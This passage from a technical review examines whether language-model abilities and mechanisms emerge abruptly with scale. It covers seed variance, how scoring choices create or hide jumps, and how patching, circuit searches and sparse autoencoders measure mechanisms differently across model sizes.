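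The experiments also showed something like a real threshold. On addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had 3 layers, or 2 attention heads per layer when depth was fixed at 6 layers. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task. The exact depth is a little uncertain, because their appendix lists two-layer models among those with the clearest split. On counting, one-layer models of every width failed on the longer problems, although all were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training. But the minimum capacity was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

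Average accuracy on counting also fell and then recovered when Zhao and colleagues increased width while keeping depth at 4 layers. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, but the share of runs that succeeded dipped. Training only the narrowest and widest models would not have revealed this dip.

Results can also vary more between seeds in larger models than in smaller ones. In another experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fit both a correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a wrong rule, based on word order. Most 3-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers. At 6 layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, because the models had settled on a rule but the seed affected which one.

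### A test on pretrained models

Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. In two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 random resets for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

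When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. When the share was 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. When it was above 20%, all of them scored roughly at chance or better. The loss on MMLU was also bimodal at the 10% share, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). However, the training loss over the 80 seeds formed one smooth peak, so an ordinary loss curve would not have shown that the runs had split.

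With the same 10% mixture, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models reached about the guessing level or better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to model size, and they may be right, but the larger models trained on the data five times and the smaller ones only twice.

These experiments show that a gradual change in the odds of success can look like a sudden effect of size, but not how often this happens in large language models. The models trained from scratch were tiny, and their tasks were chosen to be difficult to generalise. The Qwen models all kept the same pretrained weights outside the reset layers, so the differences between them are a poor guide to the differences between full training runs. Most of what they relearned was an answer format. Zhao and colleagues measured only behaviour, so a model from a failed run may still contain part of the mechanism.

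### How often luck looks like a threshold

The danger for claims about mechanisms is easy to work out. Suppose that training produces a certain mechanism in 20% of runs at the smallest of four sizes, and in 40%, 60% and 80% at the next three. Size then has a steady effect and there is no threshold anywhere. With one run per size, the possible results are:

| Result, from smallest to largest model | Probability |
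|---|---|
| Absent, present, present, present | 15% |
| Absent, absent, present, present | 23% |
| Absent, absent, absent, present | 15% |
| The same result at all four sizes | 8% |
| Present at some size but absent at a larger one | 39% |

A researcher would see a single clean step 54% of the time, and the step could appear in any of three places. Three teams that each trained the series once could therefore publish three different thresholds, each supported by a clear graph.

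If the mechanism is present in one model and absent from a larger one, as in the last row, no fixed size can separate the models that have it from those that don't. This result is worth reporting even if it looks like noise, because it is direct evidence against a sharp threshold, provided the test for the mechanism works equally well in both models. Ten runs at each size would make the problem obvious, since the chance that all ten agree at every size is below one in a million.

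### How many runs it takes to show absence

Claims of sudden appearance also need the mechanism to be absent from smaller models. Let r be the share of training runs at some size that would develop it. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all lack it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r for which this chance is still at least 5% is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For one run the limit is 95%, so a single small model could lack the mechanism even if nearly every model of that size develops it. Five runs without the mechanism lower the limit to 45%, ten lower it to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. None of the 200 addition runs at the smallest size succeeded, which shows only that the success rate was probably below 1.5%.

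The same limits apply to evidence that a mechanism is present at a given model size. If ten out of ten runs have the mechanism, up to 26% of all runs at that size could still lack it. In the repeated-sequence experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, ten out of ten runs had the mechanism at each of the two largest Pythia sizes.

A comparison between one small model without the mechanism and one large model with it is even weaker evidence. If half of the runs at each size develop the mechanism, size has no effect, but this result will still occur a quarter of the time.

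### Measurements across seeds

Several groups have trained language models repeatedly to study this kind of variation. The most useful set for questions about size is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extends the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly stable, and average accuracy on standard tests varied little between seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the loss spiked and performance dropped suddenly. A researcher with one randomly chosen run at that size would have a one in five chance of studying an outlier, and might then conclude that some ability disappears in larger models.

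Stable averages can hide differences in individual answers. The answers from runs of the same size agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each size. Runs of the larger models became more alike late in training, while runs of the smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had started. These results concern outputs, not mechanisms, but they suggest that repeated runs may matter most at small sizes, where researchers usually claim that something is absent.

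The seed makes little difference for some simple mechanisms. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four PolyPythias sizes. These heads formed at every size after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The number of training steps alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the preceding token. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly, but Trott found no sign of a minimum size within this range. The study measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

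*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports similar evidence for induction heads, the copying heads in the circuit that continues repeated text. The point in training at which they emerged varied little across three seeds in each of six training set-ups, so not every mechanism is as unpredictable as long addition. These heads help with almost any text, which may be why they form in nearly every run.

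Their location is less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter models, Trott found the strongest previous-token heads in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows how this can happen in a toy transformer with three layers and one head in each. Any two of the three heads can form an induction circuit, and the starting weights determine which two do. A researcher who mapped the circuit in one run and then looked for the same pair of heads in another could wrongly conclude that the second model has no induction circuit.

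Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this problem more broadly. They trained 50 models of each 2-, 4- and 8-layer design, and 5 of each 12-layer design. They matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, judging similarity by where the heads attend on a set of prompts. In one 8-layer design, average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. If this continues in larger models, a detailed circuit found in a single large model is less likely to reappear in a second run than one found in a small model. Depth may not be the whole explanation, because the 12-layer models were also trained on more data, from a different source. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, a version that applies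 weight decay separately, also made the heads in deeper models noticeably more stable.

The activations in the shared channel between layers were more consistent across runs than the heads were. Claims about what information a model carries may therefore remain true after retraining more often than claims about which heads carry it.

Very little of this evidence comes from models as large as the ones people argue about. According to van der Wal and colleagues, earlier releases include 25 runs of the text encoder BERT at a single size and 10 runs of GPT-2 across two sizes. Another group trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design, but did not release the intermediate checkpoints, and one size cannot show a trend. PolyPythias covers five sizes and stops at 410 million parameters. A claim that a mechanism appears at 7 or 14 billion parameters will therefore usually rest on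 one run per size, so the 95% limit on absence still applies to every smaller model in the series.

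## How the choice of score makes or hides a jump

A score can turn a smooth change into a step or average a real step away, and adding more model sizes and training runs does not fix this. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps in ability came from researchers' choice of score.

### From one token to a whole answer

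The argument starts with the loss on a single token of the answer. Suppose it falls smoothly with model size N as a power law,

ℓ(N) = (c/N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. This loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives the right token, so p = e^(−ℓ) also rises smoothly. Many tests, however, give credit only when every token is right. If an answer has L tokens and errors at different positions are independent,

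accuracy ≈ p^L.

With ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right with probability p = 0.5 gets about 0.1% of answers with L = 10 digits fully right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent. If errors cluster, as when one missed carry spoils several digits, accuracy on whole answers is between p^L and p.

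On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer moves the accuracy curve towards larger models without changing its shape. The power law gives an accuracy of exp(−L(c/N)^a), where L is the answer's length, and multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a). The transition width is therefore 1.34/a for any length of answer. All-or-nothing scoring explains why small models score near zero while their answers are improving, but it gives a narrow transition only if the loss on the answer's tokens falls fast as models grow.

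GPT-3's results on three-digit addition fit this pattern fairly well. A curve of this form through the results at 13 and 175 billion parameters has a = 0.93 and predicts 1.0% at 6.7 billion, where the model scored 0.9%. The curve has a width of about 1.4 and, unlike the narrower logistic curve in the previous section, needs no arbitrary ceiling. It predicts 48% for the missing model of 48 billion parameters. It fails for the smaller models, since it predicts practically zero at 2.7 billion, where GPT-3 got 0.75% right.

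### Tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved steadily. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models were above chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

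Because the answers stayed the same, only the score can explain the difference between the two curves. It is less certain that the underlying improvement is smooth, because the largest model is about 25 times the size of the next largest, and an abrupt improvement between those sizes would look gradual.

They also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that another researcher had labelled by hand occurred under two scores. One was exact string match, and the other was multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This share would mean more if we knew how many of the tasks use those two scores in the first place. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities for the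 options and the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues add that chance alone could produce some sharp curves, given about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families. (That makes 88,000 combinations, although the paper gives a million.)

The clearest test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created a jump that nobody had reported. It used autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the number of images with an error below a cut-off rose suddenly for some choices of cut-off. This result doesn't rule out real jumps, and the paper claims only that some reported jumps come from the choice of score.

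### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some thresholds remain when the score is changed. They plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same text corpus, tokenizer and basic architecture.

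On 12 test sets, half English and half Chinese, models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size. Performance on eight sets improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, the maths word problem set GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to the guessing level on them.

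For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score, and the tipping point remained under both. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always answers A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% has 0.75 (lower is better). Neither model uses the question, so only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something about the answers. They raise the same objection to the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown.

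Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. For a fixed number of training tokens, loss falls with size as

ℓ(N) = ℓ∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where ℓ∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. A threshold at loss η then corresponds to the size

N* = N₀ · (η − ℓ∞)^(−1/α).

Training on more tokens lowers the loss at every model size, so the threshold size N* falls. On this account, a threshold size applies only to one training recipe, and size matters only through its effect on the loss. The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be assumed to hold for other tokenizers or texts either, because loss depends on both, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

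Their evidence supports the claim that scores start to rise above the guessing level at a certain point, but they describe the climb after it as gradual, so the transition need not be abrupt. They also did not try a continuous score on the two maths sets. The p^L argument applies most directly to those sets because their problems require a chain of correct steps.

### Probability on the wrong answers

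A later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), explains why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict. It covers five model families and 12 benchmarks, and measures how closely models' scores on each question followed their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer among all possible tokens. That share fell to about 40% when the right answer's probability was divided by the total for the listed options. It was lower still for accuracy, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

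The way a model spreads probability over the wrong options weakens the score's correlation with compute. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to the right option out of four. If the rest is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the answer counts as correct. If one wrong option has all of the remaining 0.6, the answer counts as wrong. These shifts don't cancel out when averaged over questions. The weaker correlation can produce an irregular curve that a researcher mistakes for a jump. The three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper all took part in this work, which qualifies their earlier use of the Brier score.

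Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. The log probability of the right option can therefore improve smoothly even if the model gets no better at telling right options from wrong ones. Du and colleagues make the same objection to studies that track only the perplexity of correct options. So a score may change smoothly because it measures something other than the ability being studied.

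Accuracy itself can also be predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and fitted

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy (rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero), C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The p^L argument leads to the same form, since −log(p^L) is L times the loss on one token. Across 12 benchmarks, the fits predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about 2 percentage points on average, and to within 5.6 points on GSM8K. But Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that were less than 5 points above guessing, and their predictions were reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed by task. The formula describes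 the climb well and is of little help in finding where it starts, which is what a claim of sudden appearance is about.

Barez and colleagues and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) both conclude that continuous scores remove some reported jumps but not others. For example, the addition runs of Zhao and colleagues still fell into two clusters under a continuous error score.

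### Averages that hide a jump

Averaging a score over many tokens can also hide a jump. Suppose that at some model size a mechanism forms that lowers the loss by 2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) on 0.1% of tokens. On those tokens, the probability of the right token rises more than sevenfold, for example from 0.10 to 0.74. The mean loss over all tokens falls by only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats, which is easy to miss on an ordinary loss curve.

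*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the fall in mean loss is largely made up of stepwise drops in the loss on individual tokens. The researchers trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, and tracked the loss on each token of a fixed text. The mean loss fell as a smooth power law, while the loss on a single token typically stayed on a plateau, dropped, and settled on a lower one. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token and could reconstruct the slope of the mean loss from where the drops occurred.

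The results from Wang and colleagues are some of the most direct evidence that a smooth curve across model sizes can hide localised changes. They don't show that the changes are abrupt, because an S-shaped curve fits a slow decline as well as a sudden one. Wang and colleagues also tuned the architecture and training settings at each size, so size was not the only thing that varied.

Even the loss on a single example can be an average, because one example can require several skills and the model may learn them at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched digit positions. They also found a group for carrying a digit, but only when they split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights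 had moved.

Gains on some examples can also cancel losses on others. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) followed grammatical knowledge during training and found breakthroughs that improved performance on some subsets of the data and worsened it on others, while the overall score showed little sign of them. Both studies concern training time, so they show that averages can hide abrupt changes, but not how often this happens across model sizes. Anyone who inspects thousands of tokens will find a few that jump by chance, so a jump found by searching through subsets needs confirmation in other training runs.

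### Scores for mechanisms

Researchers who study mechanisms often report how many parts they found, or only whether the mechanism is present, and either measure can make a gradual change look like a step. Suppose 20 attention heads have nearly equal scores on some test, averaging 0.44, 0.48 and 0.52 in three models of increasing size. A cut-off of 0.50 gives counts of 0, 0 and 20, while a cut-off of 0.46 gives 0, 20 and 20. The cut-off of 6 for outlier features could create a step in the same way. Reporting the count at several cut-offs is an easy check, because a step that moves whenever the cut-off moves probably comes from the cut-off.

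Whether a circuit is reported as "found" or "not found" also depends on the sensitivity of the test. Suppose that removing a circuit lowers accuracy by 4, 8 and 12 percentage points in three models of increasing size. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 points, so an effect must reach about 10 points to count as significant, and the circuit is found only in the largest model. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the threshold falls to about 3 points and the circuit is found in all three.

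Baherwani and colleagues used a yes-or-no rule of this kind for Pythia, counting a capability as present if the right token was the model's most likely output. The result can change when the right token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.32 while another token's stays at 0.31. But the right token's probability also jumped at the same point in training as the result, so the sudden change did not depend on the rule.

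To find BIG-Bench tasks with possible jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues used an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared difference). This ratio becomes unstable when the typical change is close to zero. Five models with accuracies of 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 3.0% get a score of 20 because the typical change is only 0.1 points. Five models that climb evenly from 0% to 80% get a score of 4.

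Interpretability researchers often report the share of a behaviour that a circuit restores:

share = (restored − damaged) / (intact − damaged).

In a small model that can barely do the task, the probability of the right answer might be 0.020 when intact, 0.010 when damaged and 0.014 when restored. The share is 40%, but an error of 0.005 in the restored value could make it anything from −10% to 90%. In a large model with values of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.66, the share is 80%, and the same error changes it by less than one point. A series of such ratios can seem to show a mechanism settling into place when only the denominator has grown. Giving the three values separately avoids this. (Whether the tool that finds the circuit works equally well in both models is a separate problem.)

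### Matching the score to the claim

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating easy from hard problems, varying the prompts, and removing worked examples from them. These checks are useful, but a continuous score isn't always the right one. In multiplication, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A model that learns this shortcut improves its edit distance without getting closer to a general multiplication procedure. Smooth improvement in edit distance therefore can't show that the general procedure develops smoothly.

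The right score depends on the claim. Someone who needs correct sums should count only sums with every digit right, since an answer with one wrong digit is useless to them. A steep rise in that count is a real change in the model's usefulness. Someone who claims that a mechanism appeared needs to measure what that mechanism contributes to the output. This sometimes requires an all-or-nothing score too. For example, the circuit that continues repeated text needs both of its heads, so it doesn't work in a model that has only one. A forecaster would still want to measure the two heads separately, because one may be well developed before the circuit works.

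## Measuring the same mechanism in models of different size

Even a well-chosen score can show a false trend if the tool used to measure it works better in some models than in others. A mechanism that exists at every size may seem to first appear in larger models because the tool can detect it only there. Larger models may also spread a mechanism over so many parts that no single part matters much, which can make the mechanism seem to be missing.

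Suppose a mechanism contributes equally to the right answer in two models, but is spread evenly across 3 attention heads in the small model and 12 in the large one. Removing one head reduces the effect by a third in the small model and by about 8% in the large one. A researcher who counts only heads responsible for at least 10% of the effect will find 3 in the small model and none in the large one.

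### Probes in wider and deeper models

A linear probe fits one weight for each dimension of the activations, and larger models usually have more dimensions. Pythia has 512 at 70 million parameters and 2,048 at 1.4 billion. Given 2,000 training examples, a linear probe with 2,048 dimensions can fit practically any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, while a probe with 512 dimensions can fit almost no random set. Accuracy on the training examples therefore can't be used to compare the two models. Testing on new examples solves this problem, but the wider probe may have overfitted more, which can hide information that the larger model contains.

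Probing every layer and reporting the best result also biases the comparison toward deeper models. Suppose the property is absent from every layer, and measured accuracy averages 50% with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 6 layers will average about 54% and the best of 24 about 56%. Choosing the layer on separate data removes this bias, and repeating the procedure with shuffled labels gives each model its own baseline. Even then, showing that a model uses the property requires a causal intervention.

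### Patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with another value, often one from a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. To test a circuit, researchers usually leave its parts alone, overwrite everything else, and calculate what share of the model's normal performance remains. They call this share the circuit's faithfulness.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much a circuit's measured faithfulness depends on details of the method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is Mary, and 100% faithfulness means the circuit scores Mary above John by the same margin as the whole model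 does.

The researchers who discovered the circuit had measured a score of 87% by overwriting whole attention heads with average activations. Overwriting individual connections between parts of the model instead gave much higher scores, often well above 100%. Taking the replacement values from a single other prompt, rather than an average over many, lowered the scores. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

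The replacement value can determine which parts belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a toy transformer whose program they knew. The model uses one of its connections only for the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Overwriting the connection with zeros destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count when the replacement values come from another prompt, because they carry the same position information. Two teams that study different model sizes with different replacement values could therefore report different circuits even if the models work identically.

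### Circuits from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

The most thorough early comparison across sizes came from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia models at 154 checkpoints, covering 300 billion training tokens. They measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. The four tasks were:

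- naming the right person, as in the John and Mary sentence;
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name;
- completing a range of years with a later year;
- making a verb agree with its subject when another noun stands between them.

For each model and checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept 80% of the model's performance when all the others carried activations from a contrasting prompt.

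The important parts of the mechanism formed after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the naming task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters had learning curves more like that of the 160-million-parameter model than those of the models in between.

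The algorithm for the naming task was also similar across sizes. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the name that remains. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head. The share was generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the last step. Individual heads sometimes changed roles during training. One name-mover head in the 160-million-parameter model stopped copying names after 30 billion tokens, but the algorithm stayed the same.

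Tigges and colleagues found the main steps of the naming circuit throughout a range of model sizes spanning 1.2 orders of magnitude. This is a good counterexample to the idea that mechanisms generally appear abruptly as models grow. But they chose their tasks because small models can do them, so the study had little chance of finding a mechanism that only large models have. They say that harder tasks may show different trends. They also studied only one model family.

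Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models contain more parts, but the evidence for this trend is weaker. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for the task with years does. The circuit sizes are also averages over all checkpoints, including early ones at which, as they note, the circuits are generally not meaningful. The smallest circuits for the naming task came from the 70-million-parameter model, which never learned that task. A circuit has to keep only 80% of its model's performance, so it can be very small when the model can barely do the task.

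### When different circuits are one mechanism

A circuit search can return different connections each time even when the mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this in five Pythia models with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, after which the model has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control condition, and ran three searches for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

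The table shows how the search results varied with model size. Overlap is the number of connections shared by two circuits from repeated searches within the same frequency band, divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The numbers of connections kept are approximate and come from the circuits the researchers used to set up the search.

| Model | Possible connections | Share kept | Number kept | Overlap |
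|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 | 0.80 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 0.59 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 | 0.45 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 0.39 |

The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million one, so it has only about an eighth as many possible connections. Whether circuits grow or shrink with model size depends on whether one counts their connections or calculates their share of all possible connections, and neither measure changes consistently with size. The researchers also chose the search's threshold for dropping a connection separately for each model, and moving it one step up or down changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three.

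In the largest model, two searches on the same task and the same kind of words found circuits with an overlap of only 0.39, but the circuits still performed the same function. Connections found for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

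Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from another prompt that had a different answer. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, even when the prompts came from different frequency bands. If circuits transfer between conditions and their activations are interchangeable, there is little reason to call the circuits different mechanisms.

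The 70-million-parameter model's accuracy on the task was between 30% and 67%, depending on word frequency, while the larger models reached at least 92.9%. Swapping activations worked only 47% of the time in the 70-million-parameter model. This low rate shows that the model is bad at the task, but is little evidence about whether its mechanism is half-formed or different. The rate was also 47% when both prompts came from the same frequency band, which roughly matched the model's ordinary accuracy on those prompts.

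Researchers can't transfer a set of connections directly from a small model to a larger one with different layers and heads. They therefore have to compare models of different sizes by what the parts do, as with the three steps that Tigges and colleagues measured.

### The same test at every size can still mislead

Using one method for all models removes some of these problems, but the method may work differently at different sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions and added the connections found for only one frequency band. The table shows how many percentage points this added to accuracy on that band, for three ways of overwriting the rest of the model.

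| Model | Values from another prompt | Zeros | Average values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.2 | −11.5 | 11.5 |
| 160M | 30.4 | 12.7 | 40.1 |
| 410M | 45.0 | 0.1 | 36.1 |
| 1B | 51.3 | 0.1 | 42.7 |
| 1.4B | 75.6 | 0.4 | 14.1 |

When values from another prompt are used for overwriting, the added connections seem to become steadily more important as models grow. When zeros are used instead, the connections seem to stop mattering between 160 and 410 million parameters. But overwriting with zeros reduced accuracy to near chance in the models with 410 million parameters or more, so there was hardly any performance left to improve. A researcher who used only zeros could easily report that a mechanism vanishes abruptly.

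The search method can also make a mechanism falsely seem to disappear in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly searched by testing connections one by one, and above 70 million parameters the resulting circuits had accuracies of 88 to 96%. They also tried the faster gradient method that Tigges and colleagues had used, with the same number of connections. Its circuits had an accuracy of 24% in the 70-million-parameter model and only 2% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. To recover half of the full model's accuracy, the gradient method needed 1.5 times as many connections as the slower method in the smallest model and 5 times as many in the largest. Tigges and colleagues avoided this false disappearance by letting their circuits grow until they reached 80% of normal performance. But some of the growth in circuit size they reported in larger models may come from the search method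 becoming less efficient.

Results also depend on which connections a test leaves intact. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected part, including those the search rejected. This more lenient test raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 points in the 70-million-parameter model and by 85 points in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reconstruct those activations. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Most of the evidence below concerns autoencoders, but transcoders also have a limited number of features and predict imperfectly, so similar problems are likely.

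Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of the smallest GPT-2. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 that lacked a close counterpart in the one with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's reconstruction was noticeably worse on text where this feature was active, so it had missed information and not just divided it differently. Both dictionaries came from the same language model, but if the larger one had come from a larger model, the feature would have seemed to emerge with model size.

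Larger dictionaries can also lose features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with separate features for colours and shapes. A larger one may have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square", because it can then represent each object with one active feature. Someone who looks for a "blue" feature in the larger dictionary may find none, although the model still represents the colour.

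Using the same dictionary size for every model does not make the models comparable, because a fixed number of features describes a larger model less completely. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) studied a series of models built like GPT-4 and found that larger models need more features for the same reconstruction error. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, the loss rose to the level expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so even that dictionary left out much of what GPT-4 uses.

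Chance also affects which features a dictionary contains. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in random seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 30% for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The Llama dictionaries were four times as large, and larger dictionaries overlap less, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

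A model may have information even when a dictionary lacks a feature for it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. (They compared only the directions that features write to the reconstruction, while Paulo and Belrose also compared the directions that features read from.) Removing the unstable features did much less damage than removing the stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. The unstable features also occupied similar regions of the activation space in different dictionaries. A feature may therefore be missing because the dictionary divided the same region differently.

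### What makes an absence credible

A failed search for a mechanism in a small model is stronger evidence of absence if the same tool can find a known mechanism there, as a positive control. For tools that look at attention heads, a good control is the heads that attend to the preceding token, which Trott found in Pythia models as small as 14 million parameters. For dictionaries, Gao and colleagues provide 61 classification tasks for familiar properties such as sentiment and language, and check whether any single feature predicts each one. If the small model's dictionary has features that predict about as many of these properties as the large model's, the absence of another feature is more convincing. The known mechanism should also be about as hard to detect as the one in question, because a tool that finds a strong signal may still miss a weak one.

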